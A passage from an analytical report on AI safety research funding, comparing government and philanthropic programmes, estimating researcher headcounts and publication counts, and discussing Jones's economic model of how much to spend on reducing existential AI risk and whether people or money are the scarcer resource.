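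The last figure is probably too low, because work on detecting unfamiliar inputs, testing rare failures and learning by trial and error could also help with more advanced systems. But $10.9 million is probably too high for a narrow count, since a safer power grid or car is worthwhile in itself and many of these researchers would have pursued it anyway.

The Canadian programme is also broad. CIFAR's networks include one on AI-generated evidence in court and another on inequality between languages, and neither problem requires highly advanced AI. The four projects in the Alignment Project are much closer to a narrow definition of AI safety. They study topics such as rare failures of language models and whether retraining can correct bad behaviour.

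Funders also define AI safety research differently. NSF excluded research on securing learning systems against attackers, while AISI's Challenge Fund is open to work on stopping people from bypassing safeguards. A laboratory that studies how users trick chatbots into giving dangerous advice could therefore be ineligible for NSF's programme but central to AISI's.

The largest errors in totals for AI safety funding come from programmes in which safety is one theme among many. In 2022 UKRI announced £117 million for centres that train doctoral students in AI, with priorities that included health, farming and defence as well as responsible and trustworthy AI. Counting the whole sum as AI safety funding would add more than four times the Alignment Project's £27 million to the total, although most of the students may never work on safety.

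### Announced and awarded money

The table lists each sum in its original currency. Adding up a column wouldn't give a reliable total, because some sums are maximums, several include partners' money, and CIFAR's grants may also be part of the Alignment Project's total.

| Programme | Years | Announced | Awarded | University share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Fiscal 2023 and 2024 | $20m, including $5m from Open Philanthropy | $10.9m in the first round; no total given for the second | All of the first round |
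| AISI, Systemic Safety Grants | From 2024 | Up to £8.5m | At most £4m | Not given |
| AISI, Challenge Fund | From 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 per project | Not given | Not given |
| AISI, Alignment Project | 2025 and 2026 | £15m, later £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI | Over £27m, according to AISI | Not given |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | Until the end of 2027 | £59m | Not given | Not given |
| CIFAR, part of the Alignment Project | From 2026 | C$1m | C$660,000 for the first year | All |
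| OpenAI, fast grants | 2023 and 2024 | $10m | $9.9m in 2024 | Not given |
| AI Safety Fund | From 2023 | Over $10m | $3.0m in 2024 | Not given |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI safety | 2025 | $10m | 27 grants, probably close to $10m | Probably most |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI safety | 2026 | About $20m expected | Not given | Not given |
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety call | 2025 | About $40m | Not given separately | Not given |

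## What spending shows about the size of the field

Dividing yearly spending by the yearly cost of a researcher gives a rough headcount:

researchers = yearly expenditure ÷ yearly cost per researcher

Estimates of the field's size based on spending depend heavily on who is doing the research. A doctoral student costs far less than a researcher at an AI company, and few funding totals come with a count of each.

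### What $10 million buys

The table uses round assumptions for yearly costs at an American university: $45,000 in stipend and benefits plus $20,000 in tuition for a doctoral student, and $70,000 in salary plus $20,000 in benefits for a postdoctoral researcher. The overhead rates are Coefficient Giving's limit of 10% and Berkeley's federal rate of 60.5%, which doesn't apply to tuition. The company cost is Farquhar's estimate of $300,000, including overhead and computing.

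| Researcher | Overhead | Yearly cost per person | People for $10m a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | 10% | $71,500 | 140 |
| Doctoral student | 60.5%, except on tuition | $92,000 | 108 |
| Postdoctoral researcher | 10% | $99,000 | 101 |
| Postdoctoral researcher | 60.5% | $144,000 | 69 |
| Company researcher | Included | $300,000 | 33 |

The same $10 million pays for 33 to 140 people, depending on the cost per person. The low end uses Farquhar's early 2017 estimate of $300,000 per person, which he called a very loose approximation. If a company researcher now costs twice that, $10 million pays for only 17.

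Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who compiled the overview of AI safety funding, assumes that an employee costs about twice their gross salary. By this rule, the postdoctoral researcher on $70,000 costs $140,000, close to the cost at Berkeley's federal rate, and Farquhar's $300,000 corresponds to a salary of $150,000. The rule works less well for doctoral students, whose tuition doesn't depend on their stipend, and for groups that spend heavily on computing.

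An institute's budget pays for more than its researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had seven research fellows at the end of 2016 and a budget of $1.75 million, or $250,000 per fellow. The fellows probably earned much less than that, since the budget also covered managers, office staff and events.

Some spending totals can't be used to estimate headcount, because they were calculated from a headcount. Farquhar estimated how much time company researchers spent on AI safety and multiplied it by $300,000. Dividing his $1.6 million total for companies in 2016 by $300,000 gives about five people, which is just the estimate he started with.

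### When a researcher moves to a company

Farquhar warned that spending can rise without a matching rise in research. Several leading researchers had moved from non-profits and universities to Google DeepMind and OpenAI. By his figures, someone who left a poorly funded non-profit for OpenAI could cost about ten times as much for the same work.

For example, suppose the field consists of ten university researchers who cost $100,000 each, or $1 million in total. If three of them join companies at $300,000 each and nobody replaces them, total spending rises by 60% to $1.6 million, even though the field still has ten people. University spending falls by 30%.

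The higher cost of company researchers may bring some benefit, because they have access to more computing power and to unreleased models. Farquhar allowed that a researcher might be ten times as valuable at DeepMind as elsewhere, but a spending total can't confirm that judgment. To find out whether the field grew, an analyst would need to count people separately.

### Counting people

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, published in 2022, lists organisations and estimates the number of researchers at each, for a total of about 400 full-time equivalents, 300 of them in technical research. The estimates were uncertain even for small organisations. One reader's corrections would have reduced the non-technical count from 93 to about 55.

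An update in September 2025 estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), with 600 in technical work and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The author found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites.

University groups make up about 130 of the technical FTEs and 50 of the non-technical ones, or around 17% of the total. The largest are the Leverhulme Centre with 25, Georgetown's centre and the Stanford Center for AI Safety with 20 each, and David Krueger's group at Cambridge with 15.

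Readers disputed several of these numbers. A CHAI researcher thought his centre had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 listed there worked on the governance of the most advanced AI. The list also includes the non-profit Apart Research twice and omits many Chinese groups. The CHAI researcher expected the true total to be higher, because many academics work on AI safety without belonging to an organisation known for it.

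The growth rates are less reliable than the totals. The author assumed each organisation had always had its current number of staff, which overstates staff numbers in the early years. Technical staff grow by 21% a year in his model, while the two totals of 300 and 600 imply 26%.

Even so, the headcount gives a rough check on university spending. At the doctoral and postdoctoral costs in the table above, 180 people would cost $13 million to $26 million a year, or 2% to 5% of the $566 million that donors reported giving in 2025. Actual spending is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out professors' salaries, large computing bills and any groups missing from the list.

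Dividing the whole $566 million by 1,100 people gives $515,000 each, which is implausibly high. At $144,000 per person, the money would pay for about 3,900 people. The figure is high partly because donors' totals include awards for several years, as well as conferences, training and computing. The headcount is probably also too low. But companies or governments pay some of the 1,100 from other money, so donors spend even more per person they support.

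Nobody seems to have published a similarly detailed count for 2026. One extrapolation of the 2025 figures gives about 1,400 people, but a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving thought this was too low because the earlier count had missed company staff and academics.

### Counting papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown, estimates the field's size from publications. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that researchers released about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023, about 2% of all AI research. The yearly number rose by 312% over that period, or roughly 33% a year.

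ETO trained a machine learning model to pick out safety articles from a database of academic literature. ETO deliberately defined safety broadly, to include security and related concerns, and the model sometimes selects irrelevant articles. The count covers only articles with English titles and abstracts, so it misses work published solely in Chinese. It also leaves out companies' unpublished research.

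The 45,000 articles work out to an average of 7,500 a year. If the 400 people in the 2022 headcount had written them all, each would have written about 19 a year. Most must therefore come from researchers outside that headcount, such as people who study privacy or the reliability of image recognition.

*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, by Riedel and Deibel, uses a much narrower definition. TAI is transformative artificial intelligence, or AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. The database includes a paper only if concern about such AI motivated it, and excludes papers that their authors would probably have written anyway. For 2016 to 2020, it lists about 360 formal papers and books from organisations with an explicit safety focus, or about 72 a year. ETO's yearly average is about a hundred times larger. The two counts cover different periods, but most of the gap comes from their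 definitions.

ETO's 2% is therefore a poor guide to the share of AI research money that goes to safety. Even if every paper were classified correctly, a count of papers wouldn't measure the staff time and computing that went into them. The same is true of a count of CSER's publications.

Paper counts can also change in ways that spending doesn't explain. Riedel and Deibel found that technical papers from safety organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, while the total from all organisations fell from 92 to 82. The number of blog posts and similar technical work they found rose from 125 to 161. They considered the pandemic, missing papers and a move towards blog posts as explanations, but couldn't choose between them.

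### Citations and budgets

Institutes rank differently by budget than by citations. In the pseudonymous donor's review for 2020, which used Riedel and Deibel's data, FHI had by far the most citations for non-technical research such as forecasting and governance. But Georgetown's centre had received a founding award of $55 million, more than twice the total Open Philanthropy gave FHI over FHI's lifetime.

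This doesn't show that FHI used its money better. Georgetown's centre opened only in 2019, so its papers had had little time to attract citations, and much of its award was still unspent. FHI had published throughout the five years.

Riedel and Deibel divide a paper's citations equally among the organisations that employed its authors or funded the work. If a paper has 90 citations and three organisations were involved, each gets 30, even if one did nearly all the research. An organisation can also gain credit by funding a paper whose authors all work elsewhere.

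Papers on the edge of the field can distort the ranking further. Research on self-driving cars, for instance, has a far larger audience than research on controlling superhuman systems. Including one popular borderline paper could move an institute up several places without any change in its budget. Riedel and Deibel warn that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper, which is a poor guide to its importance.

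### From "small" to "underfunded"

Headcounts and paper counts can show that the field is small, but not whether it is underfunded, which depends on what more money would achieve. Jones (2025) uses standard economics to try to answer that question for the United States in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*

American regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the yearly GDP per person of $85,000. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

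Since no spending can be sure of removing the whole risk, Jones also needs a formula for how much it removes. It is equivalent to:

*δ* = *δ*₀ × [(1 − *φ*) + *φ* × (1 − *ξ*)^(*sT*)]

Here *δ* is the remaining risk of extinction, and *δ*₀ is the risk with no spending. *φ* is the share of the risk that money could ever remove, and *ξ* is the fraction of that share that spending a full year's GDP would remove. *s* is the share of GDP spent each year, and *T* is the number of years before the danger arrives.

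In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, a year's GDP would remove half of that, and the danger arrives in ten years. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
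| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

He then runs 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn from wide ranges, giving future generations no weight. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP across the simulations. It is at least 1% in 65% of them, but it is zero in 33%, mainly because the risk is very low or spending hardly reduces it.

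DT Next's *Future-proofing* (2025), a reprinted New York Times column, compares one percent of American GDP, about $300 billion, with McAleese's estimate of global spending in 2024, which is a little over $100 million, or about 0.03% as much. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) concludes that spending should be more than a thousand times higher ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). The gap is now smaller, since the $1.85 billion that donors expect to give in 2026 is about a 160th of $300 billion.

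### How much risk a dollar removes

Jones's conclusion depends most on how much spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. In the baseline, the first $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 in 9 million. Across 340 million Americans, that saves 39 lives on average, worth $390 million if each life is valued at $10 million. If the first $1 billion went to unusually good projects and removed ten times as much risk, it would be worth $3.9 billion. A project that accidentally sped up the development of dangerous systems would have a negative value.

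The calculation also suggests a problem with the 15.8% result in the March 2025 version of the paper. Spending that share for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but lowering the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000. The model seems to base the fall in risk on ten years of spending, but the cost on only one.

If the cost included all ten years, the best spending in the baseline would be zero. Spending a year's GDP would have to remove about 80% of the removable risk, instead of 50%, before any spending was worthwhile. Jones's purely selfish argument is therefore weaker than it looks, but spending about 5% of GDP a year would still be justified if future people counted as they do in the last row of the table.

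In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari writes that it is clear what people gave up to avoid Covid-19, but much less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how companies develop AI, so the cost of safety is hard to separate from the cost of slower or different development. Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison and puts American spending on preventing it at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

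Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest significantly but doubts that governments will spend as Jones recommends. She tests this against asteroid defence, on which the United States spent perhaps $3 billion over ten years. By her rough estimate, this spending cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would use.

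By that standard, asteroid defence is underfunded too, although the technology it needs is much clearer and the public strongly supports it. Chevalier suggests that people may not understand very small risks, or may not value preventing extinction as highly as the sum of individual lives. Countries can also leave the cost to others, since research that prevents extinction protects everyone.

Another objection to the test of $10 million per life is that charities that work in poor countries, which can save a life for around $5,000, would also deserve far more money under it. A donor with a fixed budget still has to ask whether AI safety or global health would do more good with the next dollar.

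### Are people scarcer than money?

More funding may achieve little if institutes can't spend the money they already have. CHAI and the Global Priorities Institute spent far less than they had budgeted around 2020, and FHI left much of its 2018 award unspent.

These cases show that money wasn't the immediate limit at the three institutes, but they don't show that good researchers were scarce. Oxford's hiring freeze stopped FHI from employing people it had already found, and the pandemic disrupted all three. A better test would compare how many suitable candidates an institute turned down for lack of money with how many posts it left open for lack of suitable candidates. None of the institutes published either number.

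Evidence from 2026 suggests that the shortage is mainly of experienced people. Junior researchers are plentiful. Training fellowships expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than the 2025 count of everyone employed in the field, and many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Organisations have much more trouble finding experienced managers and senior researchers who can supervise junior ones.

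A university professor can supervise only so many students, which limits how many researchers extra funding can add. If a professor has room for six students and already has five, funding for five more would add only one unless the university also hires another supervisor. Finding one could take years, so an award for ten students might stay partly unspent even with hundreds of good applicants.

Many donors also have too few people to decide where money should go. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that several funders were worried about finding enough staff to manage future donations. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) announces that a funder extended a hiring deadline because it had too few applications. Manifund lists 70 full-time staff at Coefficient Giving, or one for every $14 million the funder expects to give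 in 2026, and only two at the OpenAI Foundation, or one for every $125 million.

Funding is growing faster than the available grantmakers can easily handle. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building more than doubled in 2025, from $168 million in 2024. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

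*We need unhobbled donors* argues that money is still a limit, because large funders may leave risky projects without support and rapid grants are too scarce. Both sides can be right. A donor may have $1 billion to give but too few staff to assess a new research group's application for $50,000, so the group goes without the money.

Money can also relieve a shortage of people, though often slowly. Higher salaries could persuade senior researchers to leave AI companies for universities within months, but training a new doctoral student takes several years. In the meantime, spending may rise much faster than the number of researchers. If donors give $1.85 billion in 2026 and the field has 1,400 people, that is $1.3 million per person, more than twice the figure for 2025.
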